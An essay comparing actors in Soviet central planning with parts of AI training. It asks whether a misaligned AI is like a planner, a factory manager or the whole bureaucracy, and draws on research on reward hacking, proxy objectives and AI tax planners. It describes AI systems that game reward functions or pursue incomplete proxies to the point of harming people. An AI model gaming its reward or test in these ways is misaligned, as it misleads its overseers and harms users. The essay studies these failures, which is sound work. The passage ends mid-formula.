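# Which actor in a planned economy corresponds to a misaligned AI system

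## The actors in a planned economy and the parts of an AI system

In a planned economy, a central authority decides what firms produce and who receives it, decisions that buyers and sellers make through prices in a market economy. The Soviet Union had the largest planned economy, from the late 1920s until the reforms of its last years. The state owned the factories, gave each one output targets, and rewarded managers for meeting them. Managers often met their targets by producing goods of little use to anyone.

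Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite those factories as a warning. Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does, and the system can earn high scores in ways its developers never intended. The comparison leaves open which Soviet actor corresponds to the AI system. Soviet planning involved a leadership with political goals, a commission that turned the goals into numbers, ministries that passed the numbers on, and factory directors who had to meet them. If the AI is the factory director, the lesson is about gaming a measure. If it is the planning commission, the lesson is about choosing what to measure. It's also possible that no single actor was at fault and that the right counterpart is the whole hierarchy. Choosing between these requires some detail about who did what in Soviet planning and who or what does it in AI development.

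### An order on its way down

Historians know the inside of the Soviet system fairly well, because Russia opened the state and party archives in the early 1990s. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) used them to reconstruct how industrial orders travelled in the 1930s. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was at the top, and its members overlapped with the government cabinet. Gosplan, the State Planning Commission, worked under the Politburo and was the planner, the central body that turned political goals into numerical targets. The ministries came next, each divided into main administrations (*glavki*, singular *glavk*) for branches of industry. The enterprises, meaning factories and farms, were at the bottom, each run by a director, or enterprise manager.

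Quarterly plans steered production more than the five-year plans did. On 2 September 1936, Stalin's deputy Lazar Kaganovich wrote to Stalin, who was on holiday, with the Politburo's figures for the fourth quarter. Industry was to produce 19.7 billion rubles' worth of goods, 17.3 percent more than in the third quarter, and the railways were to load 91,000 cars a day. There were also figures for investment, sugar and vodka. Markevich and Gregory call this the most detailed set of Politburo instructions on record, but the figures they quote include none for steel. Gregory (2003), in *Bergson’s Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, concludes that the leadership consistently set only grain collections and the investment budget. Its other instructions had little practical effect, although Politburo members argued at length about truck designs and tons of steel.

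Gosplan filled in much of the rest. It employed about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, while the party's Central Committee had a staff of fewer than 400. Gosplan chose the preliminary targets for each ministry and then bargained with the ministries over outputs and supplies. The cabinet usually approved its draft with a few changes. Gosplan had mostly aggregate data on the economy. The ministries tried to keep the plans of individual enterprises from it, and even argued that disclosure would endanger national security. Gosplan also had less at stake than the people it planned for. Gregory notes that it bore no responsibility for bad plans.

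The ministries did answer for fulfilling the plan. Each had between 1,000 and 8,000 specialists, so they knew far more than Gosplan, and they used that advantage to keep their plans as general as possible. An *indicator* is the quantity by which superiors judged performance, such as tons or rubles of output, and a *target* is the level of that indicator that an enterprise had to reach in a given period. In heavy industry, the metals targets went to a glavk called Gump, which divided them among the steelworks. Targets for pig iron, steel, ore and coke arrived first, those for rolled steel much later, and those for costs and productivity last, if at all.

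Plant managers knew their furnaces and used that knowledge to bargain over targets. In 1937 one works cited an accident at a blast furnace and asked for a lower pig-iron target. Another, the Petrovsky works, asked to produce less because repairs were overdue, and Gump told it to put off the repair and make more sheet iron. Plans also arrived or changed after the quarter had begun. The Kuznetsk steelworks received its plan for metal spikes three weeks into the quarter, and on 9 June, with three weeks left, Gump raised one plant's quarterly target for an ammonia product from 6,080 to 6,290 tons. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), the ratio of performance to plan determined the rewards and reputations of most officials and managers.

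Markevich and Gregory found that the people who had to fulfil the plan did most of the operational planning. Enterprises drafted decrees for their glavk to sign, glavki drafted them for the ministry, and ministries drafted them for Gosplan. They call this a "nested dictatorship", in which every level commanded the one below and obeyed the one above. The popular picture, in which a planner fixes a measure and a factory responds to it, is therefore about half right. Their evidence comes mainly from the files of two industrial ministries in the 1930s, though ministers were still complaining about constant plan changes in 1946.

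### A report on its way up

When the quarter ended, enterprises sent figures back up. They had a few days to report their output and 15 days to file the full quarterly report (Grossman 1960, *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*). Ministries added up the reports of their enterprises (Max Grunberg, in an article reposted as P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*). They had to, because nobody at the top could read everything, but this left subordinates to decide what the leadership saw. Information formally moved only up and down (Ickes 2007, *Lecture Note on the Command System*). Only the top could compare one use of steel with another, and it had to do so with the coarsest figures.

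Soviet authorities used the same numbers to check whether enterprises had fulfilled the plan, to draw up the next plan, and to set rewards and penalties. The people judged by these numbers also helped to produce them, which Grossman thought was perhaps the greatest defect of Soviet statistics. Harrison argues that local party and government officials could become ready accomplices in false reporting, because they looked good when the enterprises below them succeeded.

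The leadership knew this and funded other sources of information. Allen, in *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a declassified CIA article, lists the people monitoring a single factory from inside: a chief accountant with a legal duty to refuse false entries, a quality inspector who risked prison, a party secretary paid by the party, and a secret-police officer with informers. The State Bank checked payments from outside. Allen concluded that production figures were usable and that only marginal manipulation went unpunished, such as "borrowing" one percent of next month's output. Grossman was less confident in the figures, but he too thought that penalties and checks limited the damage. The government merged the statistical office into Gosplan in 1930 and separated the two completely in 1948. Grossman suspected that it separated them to create a counterweight to the planners.

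Less information passed down the hierarchy than up it. *Economic Information in the Life and Death of the Soviet Command System* (Harrison, 2005) reports that the government and its main economic committee issued more than 32,000 decrees between 1930 and 1941 and published fewer than 4,000 of them. In March 1931 the Politburo forbade officials passing on Central Committee decisions from saying where the instructions came from. A manager could therefore have a precise target but know little about its purpose. Consumers had almost no part in this exchange of information. In Grunberg's account, they took what the system allocated or went without, and producers suffered few consequences for poor quality.

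### The parts of an AI system

The designers of an AI system, usually staff at a company, also start with aims too broad to compute, such as an assistant that helps people or an agent that writes good software. Nobody can check millions of attempts against an aim like that. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early agenda for the field, illustrates this with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The real standard might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours, but training has to use something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

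Designers therefore write a specification that a computer can apply. Often this is a *reward function*, a rule or a separately trained model that gives each attempt at a task a numerical score. This matters most in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the system attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its internal parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models first train them to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning. Training produces the *model*, which staff evaluate on test tasks before deciding whether to release it. After release, users give it their own tasks and send ratings and complaints to the developer.

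The designers know what they want but see only a tiny share of what the model does. The reward function contains only what they managed to put into it. The training signal is a score, and the model gets the reasons for that score only if the developers supply them in some other way. Evaluators see results and sometimes the steps that led to them. The staff's incentives include salaries, revenue and rankings. For the model, "reward" is the name of the number that guides how training adjusts it, and whether that resembles a manager's bonus is an open question.

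Matching these stages to the Soviet ones is an inference from two literatures that developed separately, and the match is inexact in places. For instance, a reward function usually stays fixed during a training run, but Gump's targets changed within a quarter.

### Proxies, reward hacking, principals and agents

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Tons of steel and visible dirt are proxies, as are indicators and reward functions in general. A *misspecified objective* is a goal given to an AI system that leaves out or misweights something its designers value. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the reward or test without doing what the designers intended. According to Amodei and colleagues, a misspecified objective would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

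Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Call a way of behaving a policy, π, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward one can expect from it under the proxy and under the true reward. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes things worse. Suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward covers both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy can therefore leave something out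 and still be safe, but only in limited cases. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomised ones, a pair of reward functions is always hackable unless both rank the policies in exactly the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The definition is strict because a pair counts as hackable if a bad switch exists, whether or not training will find it.

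Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues suggest that, in ordinary conditions, a cleaning robot that uses more bleach is probably cleaning more. But a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the proxy and true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Early success on a measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure is sound.

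The remaining two terms, *principal* and *agent*, come from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has interests or knowledge of its own. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2005) models the relationship as a small game. The principal advances a wage *w* and orders output worth *x*. If the agent obeys, it keeps *w* and the principal gains *x* − *w*. If the agent shirks, it keeps *w* and saves effort worth *e*, while the principal loses *w*. In a single encounter, the agent always does better by shirking. If the two deal with each other indefinitely and the principal dismisses anyone who disobeys, obedience is worth *w*/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent puts on the next period relative to the present one. The agent does better by obeying when this exceeds *w* + *e*. The agent may also steal the advance and invest it with a private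 network, which becomes more tempting when thieves can trust one another.

Harrison stresses that nearly everyone in the Soviet hierarchy played both parts. A minister was the Politburo's agent and the principal of the glavki.

### Who is the AI in the story?

Writing on AI safety usually treats the AI as the enterprise manager and its human designers as the planner, usually without saying so. Two Soviet stories that circulate in this writing are examples. In one, the authorities judge a factory by the number of shoes it makes, so it makes large numbers of tiny ones. In the other, a maker of machinery for vulcanising rubber declines to build a better model because the state pays by weight and the better model is lighter. Both stories lead into a discussion of an AI with a badly chosen goal. Research papers follow the same pattern. Skalse and colleagues' examples of proxy optimisation include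 universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and raise their ratings. The university is the optimiser in this example, and whoever designed the ratings goes unmentioned.

The same kind of anecdote also supports matching the AI to other actors. Grunberg repeats the well-known story of the nail factory and describes managers gaming the system, but he traces the problem to central planners who could not process detail and so set crude aggregate targets. In his account, the planner is more interesting than the manager. The AI could correspond to the planner, the enterprise manager, or the whole bureaucracy.

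| | Planner correspondence | Manager correspondence | Bureaucracy correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the proxy? | The AI, in pursuit of broad aims from its designers | The designers | Several levels, each for the one below |
| Who optimises it? | The people and systems that must meet the AI's targets | The AI | Every level, each on its own measure |
| Who reports the result? | Those same people and systems | The AI, through outputs that the designers test | Each level to the one above, losing detail on the way |
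| Who bears the loss? | People who live under the AI's plan | Users, and designers who trusted the score | People outside the hierarchy |

The choice matters because each column locates the fault differently and so calls for a different repair. In the example of the vulcanising machines, if the AI is the manager, the fault is payment by weight, and the designers should reward something better than weight or inspect the machines. If the AI is the planner, it wrote the rule about weight, and a stricter factory inspector would only enforce the wrong rule more faithfully. The repair would have to change how the AI learns what people need from machines, or how much authority it has to set rules. If the AI is the bureaucracy, somebody in it probably knew that the lighter machine was better, but nobody who knew could act on it. The repair is to improve communication between those who know and those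 who decide.

The economist Alec Nove, whom Grunberg quotes, gave a reason to take the bureaucracy column seriously, even though it may seem to avoid choosing an actor. Nove was criticising Soviet mathematicians who hoped to optimise the whole economy. He objected that the idea of somebody defining an objective function wrongly assumes "there is only one actor". The formal definition of reward hacking also has one policy at a time facing one proxy. It applies easily to a factory with a single indicator, but less easily to a steelworks whose glavk, ministry and local party boss could each intervene.

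A correspondence is good where the same causes produce the same effects. Similar outcomes aren't enough, since tiny shoes and wasted bleach look alike but could have different causes. In Harrison's game, the agent shirks because effort is a burden, and stops when dismissal would be worse. If a trained model has no equivalent of that burden, it may still pour bleach down the drain, but the threat of dismissal doesn't help explain why. Another possible cause is that the proxy omits something and a search through many behaviours finds the omission. This could happen in both a steelworks and a training run. Where it does, the failure of a Soviet repair, such as adding one more indicator, is some evidence about how the matching repair to a reward function will go.

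## The AI as the planner who chooses the indicators

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Cosma Shalizi's essay on the mathematics of planning, uses Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983. No office could set a target for each product, so planners added products together in common units, such as tons, pairs or rubles. Any two batches with the same total then looked equal. Ten thousand pairs of winter boots and ten thousand pairs of sandals both satisfy an order for ten thousand pairs of footwear. The total leaves out warmth, durability and whether the boots arrive before winter. Managers can exploit these omissions, but a planner who has left something out can do harm even if every manager is honest.

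In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott uses *legibility* to mean what officials gain by arranging land, people and work so that someone at the centre can count them. His first case, which the economist Bradford DeLong recounts in his review *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters planted large stands of Norway spruce and Scotch pine and cleared the underbrush so that lumberjacks could move about. The owners earned more for about a century. But the clearing drove out the animals and removed the rotting wood that had replenished the soil, and trees of the same age and species fell together in storms and caught the same pests. The foresters had managed the land only for timber, and it eventually became a poor source of timber.

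Scott most harshly criticized *high modernism*, the belief that a planner with a map knows best and can rearrange a whole society from it. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved five million farmers and their families into new villages, where the state could more easily provide services and collect taxes. Many farmers ended up far from their fields or on poor soil, and crowding spread cholera and livestock disease. Scott thought the damage would have been worse if the state had been stronger and the peasants had not fled, smuggled and dragged their feet. This suggests that disobedience from below protects people when the planner's measure is wrong, and that an AI planner whose orders other machines carried out exactly would remove that protection. The manager correspondence doesn't make this prediction.

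DeLong agrees with most of Scott's argument but objects that economists had made it first. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued before the Second World War that no central board could assemble what people know about their own fields and workshops. Scott mentions Hayek only in passing, and maintains that his conclusions apply to standardisation by markets as much as by states, which DeLong finds unproven. Shoppers buy tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap, and a firm that ignores its workers' know-how loses business to one that doesn't. If DeLong is right, simplification does most harm where nobody can refuse the result. He also asks why Scott didn't open with English agriculture, where systematic experiment had produced good and sustainable yields a century or so earlier. Scott chose schemes that failed, so his cases show how a simplified picture can mislead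 a planner but are little evidence of how often it does.

### What happens to whatever the measure omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. It describes the world by L attributes, which are all the things a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so once they are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can't list everything they care about for the AI (a "robot" in the paper), so they give it a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then raises the proxy as far as it can.

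Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into something the proxy measures, and raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

The second theorem gives a condition under which ending at the floor is a disaster. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When this holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute leaves the person at or below u, however low u is, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if the set fails to be compact for some u, the guarantee fails for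 at least one incomplete proxy. The set is compact, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums over separate attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

In a small example of the mechanism, an economy has ten units of resources to divide between steel goods, *a*, and housing, *b*, so that *a* + *b* = 10. People's utility is √*a* + √*b*, and the planner's proxy is *a* alone. The economy starts with 2 units in steel and 8 in housing.

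| Steel (*a*), which is also the score | Housing (*b*) | Utility | Value of a little more steel, per unit | Value of a little more housing, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.16 | no upper limit |

At first, moving resources into steel makes people better off because steel is scarce. Once the quantities of the two goods are equal, each further unit of steel is worth less than the housing given up for it. When steel reaches 8, the score has quadrupled, but people are only as well off as they were at the start. At (10, 0), the score is at its maximum and people are much worse off.

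Nobody cheated in this example. All the steel exists, and an auditor would find the output figures correct, so the usual remedies for cheating, such as inspectors and honest accountants, would change nothing. The move from (5, 5) to (10, 0) still makes the pair of functions hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. In the German forest, the neglected attributes were also inputs to the measured one, so timber yields eventually fell and exposed the mistake, whereas the score in the steel economy never falls.

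The conditions of the second theorem matter here too. Because housing can't fall below zero, utility stops falling at 3.16. If utility were ln *a* + ln *b*, it would start at 2.77, peak at 3.22, fall to −2.30 when housing reached 0.01, and keep falling without limit as housing approached zero. If utility were *a* + *b*, every split would be worth 10 and ignoring housing would do no harm. An omission is dangerous when people need some of everything and can't easily replace one thing with another, which seems to be true of most of what an economy produces.

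An obvious fix is to add housing to the proxy. Neth (2026) thought Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result was limited because it considers only proxies with missing attributes, when a proxy could also include everything in an oversimplified form. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rate. They prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives human value to η or below if and only if there is a state worth η or less from which no attribute can rise without another falling. In one of their examples, an AI running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

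In the steel economy, a planner who maximises 3√*a* + √*b* chooses (9, 1), where utility is 4.00, less than at the start. The break-even weight is 2, which leads to (8, 2). A planner who counts everything people want but overrates steel by a factor of more than two would therefore have done better to leave the economy alone. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that they don't know how likely training is to produce one. They favour designs that optimise less hard, such as a quantilizer, which picks an action from the best-scoring fraction instead of the single best. In the example, that would mean stopping before (8, 2), but the planner would have to know where that point is.

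Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, but if the economy already uses all its resources, the robot can do nothing, because producing more steel would mean producing less housing. The other is to replace the proxy regularly, each time rewarding the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. They prove that this improves outcomes in small steps, as long as the robot wastes nothing and makes only small changes between corrections. The planner would reward steel until the economy reached (5, 5) and then stop.

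Soviet planners also revised their orders constantly, but this didn't help because the revisions described in the archives, such as the late rise in the ammonia quota, mostly changed the level of a target. The mathematical remedy changes which attributes the indicators measure. It requires somebody who sees all the attributes, including those without indicators, and knows which is now in shortest supply, whereas Gosplan had mostly aggregate data.

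### An AI that sets measures for others

In that model, as in ordinary AI training, a human writes the proxy and the AI pursues it. Gosplan both wrote the proxy and pursued it, whereas a chatbot that answers questions doesn't set measures for anyone. An AI therefore corresponds to the planner only if it pursues an incomplete goal by setting and enforcing measures for others, whether people or other AI systems.

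Writers who use Soviet examples don't always give the AI the same role. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical analogies for the dangers of superintelligence, includes the nail and shoe quotas. In that example the AI corresponds to the factories, which Miller argues were accurately pursuing the metric the planners gave them. Miller also discusses Trofim Lysenko, whose false theory of plant genetics the Soviet state imposed on its farms. Here the AI corresponds to the central apparatus, which rewarded ideological conformity and suppressed the evidence of failing crops.

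*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) puts an AI in the planner's position. It simulates a small economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each worker is a learning program trained to maximise its own utility. Another program, the planner, sets the income tax rate for each bracket. It receives data on the workers' positions, incomes and resources, but not their skills or preferences. The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement, adapting to each other. The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

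The workers also learned to game the taxes by alternating high and low earnings from one tax period to the next. Suppose, for example, that the tax is 10 percent on the first 10 coins earned in a period, 50 percent on the next 10, and 10 percent on anything above. A worker who earns 20 coins in each of two periods pays 12 in total, while one who earns 40 in the first and nothing in the second pays 8. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learned schedule that also has its highest rates in the middle, and reports that the workers who shifted income between periods were the high-skill ones.

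The AI planner chose a measure and its subordinates gamed it, as the correspondence predicts. But Zheng and colleagues found that the planner did well anyway. It had trained against workers who were already looking for ways around it, and could adjust its rates over many simulated years. A follow-up, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports higher social welfare than under every baseline tax, though in one scenario the lead over the US federal schedule was not statistically significant on one measure. The training is delicate because, as the *Survey* explains, each side's learning changes the problem the other is solving. The researchers had to keep the tax rates varied during training so that workers would experience many of them.

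Two features make this planner's job easier than Gosplan's. The simulator gave it true incomes, so the workers could rearrange their earnings but not lie about them. The researchers also chose its goal. One version of that goal was equality multiplied by productivity. It had no term for how hard people work, although the workers' utility fell as they worked more. Leisure in that version is like housing in the steel economy. The experiment shows that an AI planner can withstand some gaming of its incentives, but it doesn't show what happens when the planner's own objective is incomplete.

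More recent versions use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model receives aggregate histories of the economy and proposes tax rates based on the US federal brackets. Other models, acting as workers, then adapt over a simulated tax year. The planner reached about the same social welfare as the Saez formula. *TaxAgent* (2025), another language-model planner, produced the best social outcome of the four tax systems its designers tested, including the Saez formula. These planners use aggregate data to write rules for a population, much as Gosplan did, but they control only taxes and the population is simulated.

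### Shortages without cheating

Whether the planner or the manager is the better model for AI also depends on what went wrong in the Soviet economy. If gaming caused most of the damage, the managers are the ones to study. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees that it did in *Book Review: Red Plenty* (2014), on Francis Spufford's semi-fictional account of Soviet planning. He accepts that factories gamed their measures but says this "wasn't the crux of the problem", which he takes to be allocation. A good factory could stand idle because nobody above had assigned it one part it needed, and getting a replacement depended on how much influence its superiors had.

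In one of the book's stories, a Siberian pig farmer needs wood for sties or his animals will freeze. The planners mostly deal with farms in milder places and have assigned him none. A nearby factory is about to burn its spare wood because returning it to the state is too much trouble. The farmer buys it illegally, and the authorities sentence him to years of hard labour. His deal is the kind of informal repair Scott saw in Tanzania, and enforcing the plan would have killed the pigs.

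Another story extends the familiar anecdote about machines sold by weight. A tyre factory has a machine that can make 100,000 tyres a year and a quota of 150,000. Its managers are afraid to correct the planners, so they wreck the machine, hoping to receive a new model that can meet the quota. But the new model is lighter, and its maker, which is paid by weight, has declined to build it, so the managers receive another machine like the one they destroyed. Payment by weight is a badly chosen measure, but the managers wrecked the machine because a planner had assigned them an impossible quota.

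This is fairly weak evidence about history. Alexander isn't sure which of the stories are true, and says he is imposing a thesis on a book that doesn't really have one. Neither he nor Spufford measured how much output was lost to each cause. The archives lend some support, since they show that plans came late and kept changing, which would disrupt supplies even if managers were honest.

The stories also show two kinds of misallocation. The planners who forgot the pig farmer's wood presumably wanted pork but were wrong about what producing it required, which better information about farms would correct. The planner in the steel economy knows exactly what is possible but is wrong about what people want, and it's much less clear what would correct that.

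### Whether more computation or data would help

Leonid Kantorovich had invented linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a weighted sum within given limits, and in the 1960s Soviet reformers who followed him hoped to use it to plan the whole economy. The cyberneticist Victor Glushkov proposed having computers calculate directly how to allocate resources.

Shalizi estimated how much computation this would take. For the best algorithms he knew of, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so each product needs a separate variable for each place. With a thousand places, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly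 a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time. Fixed costs, such as those of running a flight however few passengers it carries, make the problem harder because no general method handles them efficiently.

Others think this obstacle is smaller. Alexander starts from the estimate in *Red Plenty* that Glushkov's scheme needed a hundred million years of computing, applies 25 doublings of computer power since 1960, and gets three years, or three days on 365 machines. Samothrakis (2024) makes a qualified argument for computerised planning in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, and says that the basic calculation isn't mainly a computational problem. Modern methods can find approximate solutions with trillions of variables if the data contain regularities, as they would here, since demand for one shoe size helps predict demand for the next. Shalizi's figure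 is a guarantee for arbitrary problems, and he allows that planning problems might have special structure, though he doubts it would be enough. On speed alone, the optimists now seem to have the stronger case, and hardware has improved a great deal since 2012.

Shalizi also argues that a computer, however fast, can maximise an objective only after somebody has supplied one, with weights that set how many towels a nappy is worth. In the steel economy, a faster computer would only reach (10, 0) sooner. Kantorovich avoided choosing weights by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and maximising the total, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Nove called the basis for such choices "planners' preferences", but no dictator has real preferences about 12 million products. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which also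 involve value judgements.

Whether an objective is misspecified also depends partly on whose preferences the plan is meant to serve. Scott observed that collective farming was a disaster for food production and for millions of peasants, but that it did serve Stalin's aims of taking grain and controlling the countryside. An AI planner could likewise be well aligned with whoever set its objective and still be terrible for the people living under the plan.

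Samothrakis accepts much of this. He describes Soviet planning as an attempt to solve the equation x = Ax + d by hand, where d is the final demand for each product, A is the inputs each product needs, and x is the total to produce. The list of products in the equation is fixed. A planner who used the figures for 2023 would, after a lot of effort, have a perfect 2023 economy in 2030. Demand also shifts while the planner is calculating. Samothrakis repeats a story from the film-maker Adam Curtis in which Gosplan's computers predicted a demand for stacked heels, which had gone out of fashion by the time factories could make them.

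His solution is for planning institutions to plan less, concentrating on goods with many possible uses, such as tools and processed materials, and leaving people to decide what to make with them. He borrows a reinforcement learning measure of power, which averages how well an agent could do from a given position across many reward functions. By that measure, flour is worth more than a ready meal. This is one answer to the steel planner's problem, because a planner unsure of what people value can at least preserve their options. It doesn't remove the choice of weights altogether, since somebody has to decide which reward functions go into the average.

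Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that an AI couldn't learn the weights from data, because much economic knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. For example, a bank manager may sense that something is wrong with a borrower but be unable to list the cues. A developer might train a model on recordings of the manager's meetings with borrowers, but somebody must first decide what to record, and might include the transcript and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. The institute concludes that a reward function can't evaluate its own weights. It also reports the opposing view of the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, who think AI could codify tacit knowledge from video, language and sensors and so erode the advantage of decentralised decisions.

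The claim that machines can't acquire tacit skills looks weak. Driving was once a standard example, and the institute concedes that cars now drive themselves, though it replies that dealing with people is fundamentally different. The point about recording is harder to answer, because it applies however capable the learner is. If nothing in the data varies with housing, no amount of training will reveal that people lack it. But an AI planner could go beyond a fixed dataset by asking millions of people what they lack, which Gosplan never could.

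Asking people what they want has limits too. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman. Sony launched it in 1979 although its surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and people discovered that they wanted one when they could buy it. A planner relying on surveys would have cancelled the product. It could have discovered the demand by making a small batch and letting people choose whether to take one, but then it would have been relying on something close to a market. Shalizi, who also has many criticisms of markets, argues that even a plan everyone has agreed on needs a way for users to report that it was wrong. He knows of no substitute that is as informative and easy to use as seeing what sells.

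## The AI as the manager who is paid by the target

A Soviet factory director didn't choose the indicators, but much of the director's income depended on them. Harrison cites figures from the economist Joseph Berliner, whose 1957 book on Soviet managers drew on interviews with emigrants. If monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan, the director lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and up to 200 percent in individual cases. For example, a director with a basic salary of 1,000 rubles a month and a 40 percent bonus would earn 1,400 rubles for producing 100 percent of the plan, but 1,000 for producing either 99 or 80 percent. Raising output from 80 to 99 percent would therefore earn the director nothing extra that month.

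Fulfilling the plan also led to promotion and earned the loyalty of deputies, who shared the gains. Repeated failure could bring reprimands, transfers and lasting career damage. Harrison concludes that most of what managers wanted, whether money, advancement or a quiet life, depended on fulfilling the plan. This makes the manager a natural counterpart for an AI system that developers train to raise a score. Harrison also warns that emigrants had often been junior staff who knew of events only second-hand, so Berliner's percentages are better evidence that bonuses were steep than of their exact size.

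### Meeting the plan without lying

Managers could raise the number a good deal without falsifying anything, for example by choosing products that scored well. Alec Nove described Soviet sheet steel as notoriously thick and heavy, which is what one would expect when plans are set in tons. *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, an article revisiting Berliner's findings three decades later, describes managers who neglected their customers' needs and made whatever was easy.

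Managers could also lower quality. *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries*, a blog post on why large organisations fail, notes that a quota for total output lets a director make a lot of bad steel or bread instead of a smaller amount of good steel or bread. In the post's example, a ministry that orders toasters might get ones that hold only one slice, the right number of toasters that don't work, or good toasters from a factory that has stopped making electric borscht cookers.

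Each plan period also ended in a rush, known as *storming*. Materials often came late, so work went slowly at first. As the deadline approached, staff worked overtime with substitute materials and improvised tools, and often made poor goods. They recovered at the start of the next month and fell behind again. The bonus helps explain this pattern, since a ton of steel could save the month's bonus if it was finished on the 31st but not if it was finished a day later.

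The most famous example is the story of a nail factory that made tiny nails when planners set its quota by number and enormous ones when they switched to weight. Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, have tried to trace the story. They found a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which one user dates to 1954, of a factory that has fulfilled its plan with a single gigantic nail. A worker asks who needs it, and an official replies that this is irrelevant. They also found a 1957 *Newsweek* report that places the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In that version the manager made only small nails under the number quota and only large ones under the weight quota, and no medium nails because neither quota favoured them.

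*Newsweek* may have repeated a joke that was already going round, and nobody on the site produced a Soviet record of the factory, so the story is best treated as an illustration. The same users cite less famous cases with better references, although a forum is still a weak source. A factory in Tambov kept making an older type of chemical equipment because its plan was in tons and the better model was lighter. People needed men's shoes in a range of sizes, but a shoe factory made 100,000 pairs for young boys because small shoes used less of its leather allocation and the extra pairs earned a bonus.

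### Paying for one part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why paying for output can be a mistake even if the measure of output is accurate. Earlier economic models treated pay mainly as a way to make people work harder. The paper adds that when a job has several parts, pay also affects how people divide their attention among them. If schools pay teachers by test results, teachers may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality, and if it also inspects the pieces, workers may keep the quality up but wear out the machines.

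Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't assume that people dislike all work. Suppose a furnace crew will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how it divides them between making steel and maintaining the furnace. Let the value of its work be √(*s* × *m*), where *s* is hours on steel and *m* is hours on maintenance, so neither is worth anything without the other. On a fixed wage, the crew follows its boss's request for 20 hours of each, and the value is 20. The boss then adds a bonus for steel but cannot measure maintenance. The crew now loses bonus pay for every hour it spends on maintenance, so it spends all its time on steel, and the value falls to zero however many extra hours it works. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among pay schemes with a fixed sum plus a rate for measured output, the best one in a case like this sets the rate at zero.

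The result is this extreme because the crew cares only about its total hours. In a more general version, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

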